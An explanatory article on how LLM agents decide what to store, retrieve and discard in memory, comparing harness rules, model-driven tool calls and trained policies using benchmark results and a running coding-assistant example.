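# Who decides what an LLM agent stores, retrieves and discards: fixed rules, the model itself, or a trained policy

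## What an agent's memory operations are and who can decide them

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software, called the harness, runs it in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as opening a file or searching the web, the harness carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next input. The actions the harness offers the model are its tools. The text the model can read at one step is its working context. Information that the agent will need later but cannot keep in that context has to go into a memory store, such as a folder of files, a database or a search index. The controller decides what to store, retrieve and discard. It can be a rule in the harness's code, the language model itself, or a policy that developers have trained for the purpose.

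### Why the working context is not enough

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Each call starts from whatever text the harness supplies (*Phronix*, 2026), and the agent must reconstruct anything the harness leaves out. A conversation seems continuous only because the harness resends the earlier turns with every call, which it stops doing when the session ends.

Within a single session, the harness could send the model everything. Context windows, which limit how much text a model can read at once, have grown a great deal. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, has a window of one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But rereading a long history can cost a lot of money well before the history overflows the window. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next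 averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the total probably counts the same history again each time the model rereads it.

Long inputs may also make the model worse. Anthropic's developer documentation (*Context windows*) warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which is known as context rot, but the evidence is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps under three conditions: history left alone, history compressed, and padding added. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the history left alone, 33% with padding and 50% with compression. The untouched history gave the best results at every length. Padding lowered success without making the decline steeper, and the paper attributes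 the decline to the number of dependent steps, not the length of the text. These results are a good reason to distrust crude cutting of the working context, but they have little bearing on what an agent should carry from one session to the next.

The case for a memory store is simpler there. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) cites results from MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier sessions. Replacing an agent that actively managed its memory with one that relied on a long context alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. Du adds that a bigger context window doesn't let an operator delete particular information or control who has access to it.

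### The memory loop

Du describes one step of an agent with memory in two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U\big(M_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; o_t,\; r_t\big)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, such as a user's message or the output of a tool. $M_t$ is everything in memory at that step. The function $R$ takes $M_t$ and $x_t$ and returns a selection from memory. The policy $\pi_\theta$, in practice the language model with its parameters $\theta$, uses the input, the selection and the current goals $g_t$ to choose an action $a_t$.

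The second equation covers what happens after the action. The function $U$ takes the old memory, the input, the action, the environment's response $o_t$ and any reward-like signal $r_t$, such as a passing test, and produces the memory for the next step. Du writes that in a well-designed system, $U$ not only appends but also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes.

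The model sees only $R(M_t, x_t)$, never $M_t$ itself, so a record that $R$ fails to return has no effect on the model at that step. The model's action depends on what $R$ returned, and $U$ then records the results of that action. A false record can therefore lead to a bad action whose results go back into memory, and Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide $U$ into two operations. Formation turns the agent's outputs into candidate records, and evolution merges these with the existing store, resolves conflicts and drops records of little use. They also note that an agent need not read or write memory at every step, and that some systems read it only once, at the start of a task. Deciding when to read or write is therefore separate from deciding what to read or write, and different parties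 may make the two decisions.

### A running example

Suppose a coding assistant works with one team. On day 1 a developer tells it never to run migrations (scripts that change a database's structure) on the production database, which serves the live system that customers use. The assistant also learns the address of the staging server, a copy of the system used for testing. On day 5 the team moves staging to a new address. Over the same period, the assistant receives hundreds of routine messages, such as test output, requests to rename a variable, and thanks. On day 8 somebody asks it to try out a new migration, and it needs both the prohibition and the current staging address.

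The prohibition comes from a thought experiment in Du's survey. An agent that handles 50 interactions a day accumulates 350 turns in a week, and by then a harness that keeps summarising old turns has compressed the history at least three times. An instruction from day one about the production database may survive the first compression and be gone by the third. Du says this mirrors reported failures in deployed chatbots and coding assistants.

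The staging address is difficult for a different reason. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Storage to Experience* that outdated knowledge often fails without any outward sign, because a statement that has become false can still be highly relevant in meaning to the question. The old address still looks like a good answer to "where is staging?"

### The five operations

Five operations cover what a controller can do to information, and Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, give their agent tools for all of them:

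- Storing writes a new record to the memory store. The record can be a one-line note ("no migrations on production") or a whole conversation word for word. The complete, unedited record of past sessions is the raw log.
- Retrieving copies records from the store into the working context.
- Summarising replaces a longer text with a shorter one. When a summary takes the place of older parts of the working context, developers call the operation compaction.
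- Updating changes a record that already exists, for instance by overwriting the old staging address on day 5 or marking it as superseded.
- Discarding removes information, either from the store or from the working context. Expiry is discarding by age.

Most retrieval relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a neural network computes from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness computes an embedding for each record when it stores it and another for the query when it searches. It then returns the $k$ records, say five, whose embeddings are closest to the query's, which is called top-k retrieval. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent efficiency, finds that most memory systems follow this basic procedure. As Du notes, such an index can find the record most similar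 to a query but not the event that caused another event. Similarity also doesn't show which record is current: "staging is at address A" and "staging has moved to address B" would probably have embeddings close together, so a search for the staging server could return either or both.

### Who decides

Du distinguishes three kinds of control over what an agent stores, retrieves and discards, and calls this control perhaps the most consequential dimension of agent memory and the least discussed.

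Under heuristic control, a developer writes fixed rules into the harness, such as retrieving the five most similar records, summarising every 20 turns, or expiring anything older than 30 days. The functions $R$ and $U$ are then ordinary code that the model doesn't control. For the coding assistant, the harness could store every message, fetch the five records most similar to the day-8 request and add them to the model's context.

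Under prompted self-control, or model-driven control, memory operations are tools that the language model calls when it decides to. The standard example is MemGPT, a 2023 system that gives the model functions for searching and editing its own memory. The actions $a_t$ now include memory operations as well as steps such as editing code or running tests. According to Du, the result depends on how well the model follows instructions and how well the prompt documents the tools. The assistant could write the prohibition to a file of standing rules on day 1, correct the address on day 5 and open the file on day 8, if it thinks to do so each time.

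Learned control optimises the memory decisions themselves, usually with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and its choices vary because it samples its outputs at random, favouring the more probable ones. A program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. Nobody has to label the correct choice at each step. The score for a memory decision can arrive very late, though. If it becomes clear only on day 8 whether a note from day 1 was worth writing, the procedure must work out how much that note contributed, given all the choices made in between. This is called the credit assignment problem. A trained assistant could save the prohibition because attempts that lost such instructions failed in training and received low scores.

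Yu and colleagues' system, AgeMem, trains the language model on all five operations together. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead leave the language model unchanged and add a small statistical controller that learns which memory operation to choose.

A trained memory policy can be hard to distinguish from a model with the same tools but no memory training, since both may issue the same calls. A developer shapes the second model's memory decisions by rewording its prompt, whereas the trained policy's decisions also depend on parameters adjusted during memory training.

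### Most systems mix the controllers

In practice, few systems belong wholly to one kind, because each operation involves at least two decisions, when to run it and what its content should be, and different parties can make them. Yang and colleagues describe a common division of labour in which rules that need little compute trigger the frequent operations, for instance when a buffer fills up, and the system saves its language-model calls for work that needs judgment, such as writing a summary or resolving a conflict between records.

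Anthropic's developer tools divide these decisions in several ways. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* compares versions of compaction that differ in who decides when it happens. In one, the API (the interface between a developer's program and the model) starts compaction once the input reaches a token count that the developer sets. In another, the developer's application requests it. Claude writes the summary in both. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a folder of files that persists between sessions. The API adds an instruction to the prompt telling Claude to view this folder first, but Claude chooses which files to open and what to write in them. The developer's application carries out the file operations that Claude requests, so it can also refuse or alter them, and Anthropic suggests that it remove sensitive data before saving a file. Anthropic also advises developers to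 periodically delete files that nobody has accessed for a long time, which is a simple expiry rule.

| Operation | System | Who picks the moment | Who picks the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction at a token threshold | Anthropic | The API, at the developer's threshold | Claude |
| Compaction on demand | Anthropic | The developer's application | Claude |
| Compaction after a self-check | Li and colleagues | The harness asks at fixed intervals; the model answers yes or no | The same model |
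| Reading memory files at the start of a task | Anthropic | A standing instruction | Claude |
| Saving a note during a task | Anthropic | Claude | Claude |
| Deleting files long out of use | Anthropic | The developer's schedule | The developer's rule |

It follows that "who controls this agent's memory?" rarely has a single answer, and a comparison of controllers has to go operation by operation. Three criteria apply to every one of them:

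- Predictability: how well a developer can tell in advance which memory operation a given situation will produce.
- Ease of debugging: how readily a developer can trace a wrong answer to its source, which may be a record that the agent never stored, a search that missed it, a summary that dropped it, or faulty reasoning over the right information.
- Cost: the money, computing time and delay that a controller adds, both in training and at each step of use.

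## Deciding what to store

An agent has to choose what to store before anyone knows what questions it will need those records to answer. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), a post on memory for the company's Claude models, opens with this problem and compares it to the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's remark that people can understand life only backward but must live it forward. The coding assistant faces this problem on day 1, when the message about production arrives among dozens of similar messages. Nobody learns until day 8 that the assistant needed to keep it.

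An agent that stores something is predicting that it will be useful later. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account of Anthropic's post from a Chinese AI news outlet, gives two cases. An agent that saves a rule predicts that the pattern will come up again, and an agent that saves a checked fact predicts that a later session will use it without checking it again.

An agent can avoid guessing what it will need later by storing everything. Disk space is cheap, and a raw log lets the agent check what happened if a note is wrong. But the agent must still find the relevant part of the log when it needs it, as PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of the same post, points out. So many systems also keep a smaller set of selected records, and something has to decide what goes into it.

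### Extraction on a fixed trigger

The simplest arrangement takes the timing out of the model's hands. The harness runs an extraction step after every turn, or after every batch of messages, whether or not anything interesting has happened. Mem0, a memory system from 2025, works this way. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaMem*, write the common pipeline roughly as follows:

$$m_i = E(C_i), \qquad M \leftarrow \mathrm{Store}(M, m_i)$$

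Here $C_i$ is the $i$-th batch of conversation and $E$ is the extractor, a separate language model call prompted to list the facts worth keeping. Its output $m_i$ is a few short statements, which the harness adds to the memory store $M$. Mem0 also chooses whether each statement should add to, update or delete existing memories. From the coding assistant's first day, an extractor might produce "the team never runs migrations on production", "staging is at address A", "the user renamed a variable" and "the test suite passed".

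A developer can say exactly when such a system will write, and the agent can't forget to do it, but the content is harder to predict because a language model still chooses it. The extractor also applies the same standard of importance to everything. Chen and colleagues object that a fact's importance depends on the user and the context. In their examples, a user may want complete records of work and none of weekend errands, and may care about a manager's final decisions but a partner's emotional reactions.

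They measured the consequence with synthetic conversations that contained both facts the user cared about and distractors on related topics. Mem0 kept 88.9% of the facts that mattered and left out only 10.9% of the distractors. It compressed the conversations but filtered out little, and each useless record it stores competes with the useful ones at search time.

### Writing through the model's own tool calls

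Charles Packer and colleagues at UC Berkeley developed MemGPT, the standard example of model-driven control. Its memory design is based on that of operating systems, which keep active data in fast memory and the rest on disk.

The upper tier of MemGPT's memory is the model's prompt, which contains fixed instructions, a queue of recent messages and a small block of text for key facts, such as the user's name or standing preferences. The model can change this block only by calling functions that append to it or replace part of it. The lower tier is outside the prompt and has two parts, a log of all past messages and an archive where the model can store longer texts. Other functions let the model search both parts.

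The harness still makes some of the decisions. It copies every message to the log automatically, so the model never has to choose whether to save the raw text. When the prompt reaches a set size (70% of the context window in the paper's example), the harness inserts a warning that older messages are about to leave the queue, so the model can first move whatever matters into the key-facts block or the archive.

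Claude's memory tool has a plainer design: a folder called `/memories` and six commands.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `view` | Lists the folder, or shows a file or some of its lines |
| `create` | Makes a new file with the given text |
| `str_replace` | Swaps one passage in a file for another |
| `insert` | Adds text at a given line |
| `delete` | Removes a file, or a folder with everything in it |
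| `rename` | Renames or moves a file or folder |

To save the prohibition on day 1, Claude would send a `create` command with a path such as `/memories/standing_rules.md` and the text of the rule. The developer's application would write the file and return a confirmation, which enters the working context like any other tool result. A `str_replace` call succeeds only if the passage being replaced occurs in the file word for word and exactly once, so a careless edit tends to produce an error instead of damaging the file unnoticed.

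Besides telling Claude to view the folder first, the API's standing instruction tells it to record its progress as it works and to assume that its context could disappear at any moment. Anthropic suggests that developers who want more control add instructions, such as one to record only what concerns a given topic. It recommends a stricter routine for software projects that run over many sessions. The first session creates a progress log and a checklist of features, and later sessions update them. Claude marks a feature as complete only after testing it from end to end, a rule that limits what may enter memory so that the log stays trustworthy.

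A model responsible for writing its own memory may not write anything. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the Continual-ARC benchmark, describes an agent harness whose memory store had still not been created after 600 sessions.

### Extraction against self-written notes

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, put both approaches on the same model. Their benchmark, CL-Bench, measures whether agents improve with experience, and one of its six tasks asks 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The designers made the database confusing on purpose. Column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere. For each question the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. If it uses $q$ queries and answers correctly, it scores

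$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{15}$$

and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that has noted where electronics reviews live and which column marks a verified purchase can count the verified purchases with one query. An agent without notes needs two or three. Halfway through, a migration renames a table and changes several columns, so some saved facts go out of date.

A strong model might score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues report the *gain*: the score with memory minus the score of the same system when it meets each question fresh. These are the results for four systems running GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026:

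| System | What it stores | Gain, database task (40 questions) | Normalised gain, all six tasks | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Statements extracted at every step | 12.9 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | Everything, in the working context | 8.3 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Notes that the agent itself revises every turn | 6.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| ACE | A playbook revised after every question | 2.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

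On the database questions, automatic extraction gained twice as much as the notepad, but I would not attribute all of that to better choices about what to store.

The two systems also retrieve differently. Mem0 searches its store and returns the ten closest records, while the whole notepad goes into the prompt. The ranking varies by task, since the notepad beat Mem0 at poker and sales forecasting. Keeping the full history did as well as Mem0 over the six tasks and cost the same. With sequences of a few dozen problems, selecting what to store had little advantage over storing everything.

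### What happened when Anthropic changed the instructions

Anthropic ran the database task on its own models for the November 2026 post. Claude began each question in a new session and carried over only a folder of notes. After answering, it received the correct answer and could edit the notes. PyTorchKR reports that Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.655 without memory to 0.838 with it, Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833, and Opus 5's from 0.564 to roughly 0.82. Under the benchmark's scoring, a rise of 0.18 corresponds to nearly three queries per question. These figures don't compare directly with the GPT-5.4 results, partly because the task circulates in two versions, one with 40 questions and the migration and the other with 30 questions and no migration (*Grounding Agent Memory*, 2026).

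According to 机器之心, the models differed a good deal in what they wrote. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files, each with a few untested guesses about why an answer had been wrong. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed once the grader had accepted them, and it wrote corrections for the others. Opus 5 was the first to follow a failure through to a hypothesis, a test and a rule for future questions. Most of its entries paired a rule with the evidence for it. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did the same.

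Better notes did not keep producing bigger gains, however. Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room a system had left to improve:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{none}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{none}}}$$

With $r_{\max} = 1$, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both come out at 0.53 and Opus 5 at about 0.6. The two newer models started from a higher score and ended at about the same one. There may be little room left to improve, because even an agent with perfect notes usually needs one query to compute an answer, which caps its score on that question at 0.93.

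Anthropic then varied the instructions. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 clearly benefited from memory when told only that they had a memory folder. Anthropic next added specific rules, one at a time, and compared the gain from memory with and without each rule. Both models lost most of their gain when told to record only failures.

The scoring suggests why. An agent that finds the right answer after eight queries has learned the table names and the price format, which would let it answer the next question with fewer queries. A rule that stores only failures discards these facts. Under the same rule, the coding assistant would never have saved the prohibition, because nothing had gone wrong yet on day 1.

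Sonnet 4.6 often didn't open its memory files, and it didn't test its guesses about why it had failed. Its score nearly doubled when Anthropic added an instruction to read the files before answering and then test hypotheses explicitly. Without being told to, it read its notes first less than half the time, while the newer Sonnet 5 did so about nine times in ten. Because the instruction combined two pieces of advice, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The first is about reading rather than storing, but stored notes help only if the model reads them.

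### Notes on a long game

In a second experiment Claude played *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 video game in which the player crosses a large map and collects badges by winning set battles. Each model had a folder that it could read and write. 机器之心 compares the folders of two models after about 10,000 steps:

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files | 413 | 9, plus a top-level `global.md` |
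| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 treated anything as potentially useful and made a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. These files kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its effort reading and tidying them. Around step 10,000, it started a fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game.

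Fable 5 wrote down only what the game wouldn't show it again. It left out the player's money and position, which are on the screen at every turn, and recorded plans, strategies and tested rules. Its `global.md` held the current goal, plans for the important battles and rules for using the memory folder. One folder held routes and the other held lessons about how the game works. After seven failed attempts to catch a very easy Pokémon, Fable 5 noted that changing the rhythm of its button presses had fixed the problem. Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game.

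This test doesn't show how many of the extra badges came from the notes, because Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025 and Fable 5 is better at nearly everything, including reading the screen and planning. A short note can also be false, and in one run a single wrong entry about a landmark's location derailed the game. Fable 5's habit still carries over to other agents. If the coding team keeps the staging address in a configuration file, the assistant should look it up there each time, because its own saved copy will be wrong from day 5. The prohibition on production migrations may exist only in a chat message, so the assistant should save it.

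### Policies learned from the user's corrections

Chen and colleagues' system, AdaMem, keeps Mem0's fixed trigger but lets users influence what the extractor looks for. It maintains a written memory policy for each context, in plain language, such as "from the manager, keep final decisions". The extractor reads the policy $P$ along with the conversation, and a second model call, $V$, revises the policy from the record $H_j$ of recent questions, answers and corrections:

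$$m_i = E(C_i, P_j), \qquad P_{j+1} = V(P_j, H_j)$$

No training takes place. The language model's parameters stay fixed, and a developer can open the policy and read it.

The test of AdaMem used five synthetic stories, each ten weeks long, in which a user talks with six recurring people and wants different things remembered about each. Each week had ten conversations followed by ten questions. After a wrong answer, the user gave the right one, and in the "explicit" condition also stated the preference behind it. Averaged over two extraction models and both kinds of feedback, AdaMem answered 84.35% of questions correctly, against 80.0% for Mem0, and stored 9% fewer records. When the store held only the facts that matched each preference, accuracy reached 96.2%, close to the 96.8% the model achieved when given the whole dialogue. Better choices about what to store could therefore in principle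 recover most of the accuracy that Mem0 loses.

AdaMem recovered only part of it, partly because its extractor did not fully follow the policies. Under explicit feedback, the policies' agreement with the user's true preferences rose from 53.3% in week 1 to 95.0% in week 10. The extractor kept 93.6% of the facts that mattered, up from 88.9% with Mem0, but left out only 20.1% of the distractors, up from 10.9%. Even with an instruction such as "keep only final decisions", the model apparently still stores much of the rest. When users only corrected answers without stating a preference, the policies themselves were unreliable, and more of the substantive revisions moved away from the user's preference (46.1%) than toward it (37.1%).

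The accuracy advantage is also fragile. On a larger set of 20 stories it shrank to 1.45 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and AdaMem scored higher on 12 of the 20. When the researchers mixed in routine requests at one to five times the volume of the original dialogue, which is closer to the coding assistant's workload, AdaMem stored 14% to 19% fewer records than Mem0, while the difference in accuracy ranged from −0.2 to +7.2 points. The benchmark also favors AdaMem because its questions cover only facts that match the stated preferences, whereas real users will sometimes ask about things they never said they cared about.

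### Whether stronger models need fewer rules

Based on its experiments, Anthropic now gives its leading models light guidance to write a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping, and leaves the rest to Claude's judgment. This approach fits the change from Sonnet 4.6, which had to be told to read its own notes, to Sonnet 5, which mostly didn't.

The evidence is too limited to establish a general law, though, because all the models come from one company and the experiments on instructions used one database task. The failures-only result shows that a bad rule can hurt a good model, but a good rule might still help it.

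Continual-ARC supports the opposite conclusion. Its agents solve a stream of small grid puzzles, each of which disappears for a while and then returns with a new input, so a saved answer is useless. Wrong submissions and requests for demonstrations use up a budget, and memory helps only if it reduces the budget used on return visits. *Told what to keep, they keep it* reports results for three agent harnesses running GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. When the agents chose what to store, memory reduced their budget use by at most 1.7 points, which is effectively nothing. One harness, hermes-agent, loaded its saved files on almost every return visit, but they contained general advice that made no difference to budget use. When told to keep one runnable program per puzzle, the same harnesses saved between 17% and 62% of the learnable budget.

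A rule seems to help when its writer knows something about the future that the model doesn't, which would reconcile these results. Whoever wrote the Continual-ARC rule knew that the same puzzle would come back with different input, which a stored program can handle. The failures-only rule wasn't based on such knowledge, and it excluded facts that the next question would need. The coding team knows that the agent must always remember the ban on touching production, and it can put that in the prompt in one sentence. The team doesn't know which debugging detail will matter next month, so a strong model's guess about that is probably as good as any rule the team could write.

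## Deciding what to retrieve

Good notes don't help an agent that doesn't read them, and Sonnet 4.6 often didn't. Reading the wrong notes, such as the general advice in hermes-agent's files, doesn't help either. The harness can choose the few records that enter the working context, either by searching with the user's message or by loading the same notes at the start of every session. Alternatively, it can give the model a search tool and let the model choose.

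### Top-k retrieval step by step

The language model has no part in top-k retrieval. The harness already holds an embedding $e_i$ for each record $i$. When a request arrives, it computes the request's embedding $q$ and scores every record against it, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, e_i) = \frac{q \cdot e_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert}$$

It then sorts the records by score and pastes the text of the top $k$ into the model's input.

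The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls toward 0 as the texts have less in common. The developer normally sets a constant $k$, though a small learned controller can choose it for each query.

Similarity to the request is a narrow measure of usefulness, so some systems add other terms. The best-known formula comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023), who in *Generative Agents* simulated a small town of 25 characters, each with a growing list of memories:

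$$\mathrm{score}_i = \alpha_1\,\mathrm{recency}_i + \alpha_2\,\mathrm{importance}_i + \alpha_3\,\mathrm{relevance}_i$$

Park and colleagues score each memory by a weighted sum of recency, importance and relevance, with all three weights set to 1. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns when the memory is created, with brushing one's teeth at the bottom of the scale and a break-up near the top. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the query. Before adding the terms, they rescale each one so that the lowest value among the candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

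Suppose the coding assistant uses this formula on day 8, when somebody writes "try out the new migration". The store holds four records that the agent has never retrieved, so recency counts from the hour each was stored. The ratings and similarities below are invented.

| Record | Age in hours | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled recency + importance + relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
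| "The new migration adds a column to the orders table" | 2 | 3 | 0.74 | 1.00 + 0.17 + 1.00 | 2.17 |
| "Tests for the new migration passed" | 24 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 + 0.00 + 0.92 | 1.74 |
| "Never run migrations on the production database" | 168 | 8 | 0.58 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.59 | 1.59 |
| "Staging has moved to address B" | 72 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.48 + 0.50 + 0.00 | 0.98 |

With $k = 2$, the harness returns the two routine messages but not the prohibition or the staging address, both of which the model needs. The prohibition has the highest importance rating of the four records, but it is also the oldest and shares fewer words with the request than the routine messages do. Setting $k$ to 3 would retrieve the prohibition here, but it might not in a real store with hundreds of routine messages, many of them about migrations.

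Without the recency term, the prohibition would rank first, scoring 1.59 against 1.17 for the runner-up. But the formula relies on recency to rank the new staging address above the old one, because the two sentences are about equally similar to any question about staging. It can't distinguish an old rule that still holds from an outdated address.

The staging address is left out for a different reason. The harness searches only with the words of the request, and "try out the new migration" does not mention a server.

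Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, compared twelve memory systems on 11 datasets and found the same weakness at scale. Retrieval accuracy fell significantly as more time separated the evidence from the question, which they count as a limit of similarity search in general. For questions that turn on the order of events, giving the model the raw history beat most of the memory systems. The most relevant results came from planning the query explicitly and balancing different kinds of search, such as embeddings and keywords. (Two of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops a memory system of its own, MemOS.)

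### Notes loaded before the request arrives

Some harnesses load a few notes without a query, before the user asks for anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps an index file, `MEMORY.md`, and more detailed files by topic. As of early 2026, the harness loaded the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever came first, into every new session. Claude had to open anything else itself.

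*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's research, explains the reason for a cap like this: too much preloaded text uses up tokens and makes the model worse at following instructions, so someone has to keep trimming it. The cap also makes a note's position in the file important. A ban on production migrations in line 12 reaches the model in every session, but the same ban in line 230 reaches it only if Claude opens the file and reads that far.

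*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), which introduced the puzzle benchmark of that name, measured the effect of preselecting the wrong notes. Each wrong answer or requested demonstration uses one unit of a 16-unit budget, and an unsolved puzzle uses all 16. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash, working in a harness called prime-agent, stored its knowledge well, saving 106 notes that included a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzles. But at the start of each session, the harness listed at most six notes, chosen before the session's puzzle was known, and cut each one off after a few lines.

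Puzzles came back 154 times after the model had saved a note about them, but the list contained a note for the right puzzle only 40 of those times.

| | Demonstrations bought per visit | Budget used | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list contained the right note (40 visits) | 0.88 | 10.6% | 40 of 40 |
| The list missed it (114 visits) | 2.11 | 23.7% | 108 of 114 |
| Same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle | 2.29 | 24.7% | |

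When the list missed, the agent did about as badly as one with no memory. The 40 visits weren't randomly assigned, so easier puzzles may be overrepresented among them, but the selection happened before the puzzle was known and can't have been tailored to it. The model could also search the rest of the store, and it searched or read the store on 43 of the 154 visits.

*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) recommends a small index that points to the detailed records. Here, an index of all the puzzles would have needed only 25 short lines, because every puzzle has an identifier.

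In another experiment, Lenton and colleagues kept the stored material the same and varied how it reached the model. GLM-5.3 Flash played the whole series of puzzles and stored its working programs and solved examples. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, then played new versions of the same puzzles. The table shows the share of the budget Qwen3.5-9B saved compared with having no memory.

| How the files reached the smaller model | Budget saved on familiar puzzles |
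|---|---|
| The harness listed six notes per session | 1% (within noise) |
| The same list, plus guidance to look in the puzzle's folder | 34% |
| The same guidance, plus a letter of about 1,800 tokens from the larger model in every prompt | 25% |
| The same guidance, plus all 71 files in every prompt (about 89,000 tokens) | 64% |

The guidance covered how to play as well as which folder to look in. But the smaller model saved nothing measurable when it had the guidance and only its own notes, so most of the gain must come from access to the larger model's files. Putting the whole store in the model's context worked best by a wide margin, but this is possible only while the store is small enough to fit.

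The smaller model with guidance didn't always use the right file well after finding it. Over the last 50 puzzles of the series, it opened a saved program on 30. The program was correct for 27 of those, and the model solved 17.

### Letting the model search

When the model does the searching, it writes a query, reads the results, and then either continues its task or searches again with a better query. On day 8 the assistant might search for "migration", find only routine messages, and then search for "staging server" because the migration needs somewhere to run. If both addresses come back, it can open the two records and compare their dates. Top-k retrieval could do none of this, because the word "staging" never appears in the request.

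*The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) uses terms from control theory to describe the difference between fixed retrieval and retrieval directed by the model. An open-loop system acts without measuring the outcome, while a closed-loop system measures it and corrects itself. Top-k retrieval is open-loop because the harness never checks whether the records it returned were useful. A model that reads its results and searches again closes the loop, but this requires extra model calls.

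The loop starts only if the model decides to search. Lenton and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna in a harness called openclaw and asked it after every puzzle to save whatever might help later. It wrote between 47 and 84 notes per run and named most of them after a particular puzzle. When puzzles returned, it opened a note named after the current puzzle on only one of 329 logged visits. The harness automatically loaded only `MEMORY.md`, which the agent had never written. When guidance named the file and told the agent to look there first, agents in all three harnesses in the study opened the puzzle's saved program before their first move on 75% to 100% of return visits.

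When a task calls for an address, the model will probably search for one. In the production database example, though, nothing in the request suggests that a prohibition exists, so the assistant has no particular reason to search for it. Standing rules therefore belong in the preloaded notes, which the model receives without searching, while search suits facts that the task clearly calls for.

Training can improve how a model searches. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a small model that researches questions by querying a search engine, reading the results and querying again until it can answer. To avoid paying for live web searches, they had it search a local collection of documents during training, which they had filled with pages an agent would be likely to look for. The trained model beat other open research agents, including some nearly ten times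 its size, on nine of ten benchmarks.

It is less certain that this skill carries over to an agent's own memory. The need to search is clear from a research question but not from a request to try out a migration, and a model would need training on such tasks to learn when to check its memory unprompted.

### Curating early or searching late

An agent may not need curated notes if it can search the raw log well enough to find what matters once a question arrives.

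Kumar makes the strongest case for this. Memory systems compress experience when they write it down, so they discard details that later turn out to matter. Searching the log postpones the compression until the question is known. Hatchery, which published the post in December 2026, gave an agent search and SQL (a database query language) over its own log of past events. Kumar reports that this matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, that the results improved with stronger models, and that revising the notes between sessions added nothing on those models. Hatchery is a vendor reporting results for a design it proposes.

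A smaller test gave a similar result. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Raw RAG beat our memory system on fact recall*, compared two ways of searching the same 204 documents at their firm, Workloft. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching text for a model before it answers.) One was a plain text search that combined keywords and embeddings, and the other was Hindsight, a memory system that turns documents into a graph of facts, people and dates. They wrote 40 fill-in-the-blank questions, each missing a distinctive detail such as a project number. The top five results from plain search contained the missing detail for 97.5% of the questions, compared with 60% for Hindsight.

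Looking further down Hindsight's list helped only a little. The full list, about 97 results per question, contained the detail for 29 of the 40 questions (72.5%), so no choice of $k$ would have found it for the other 11.

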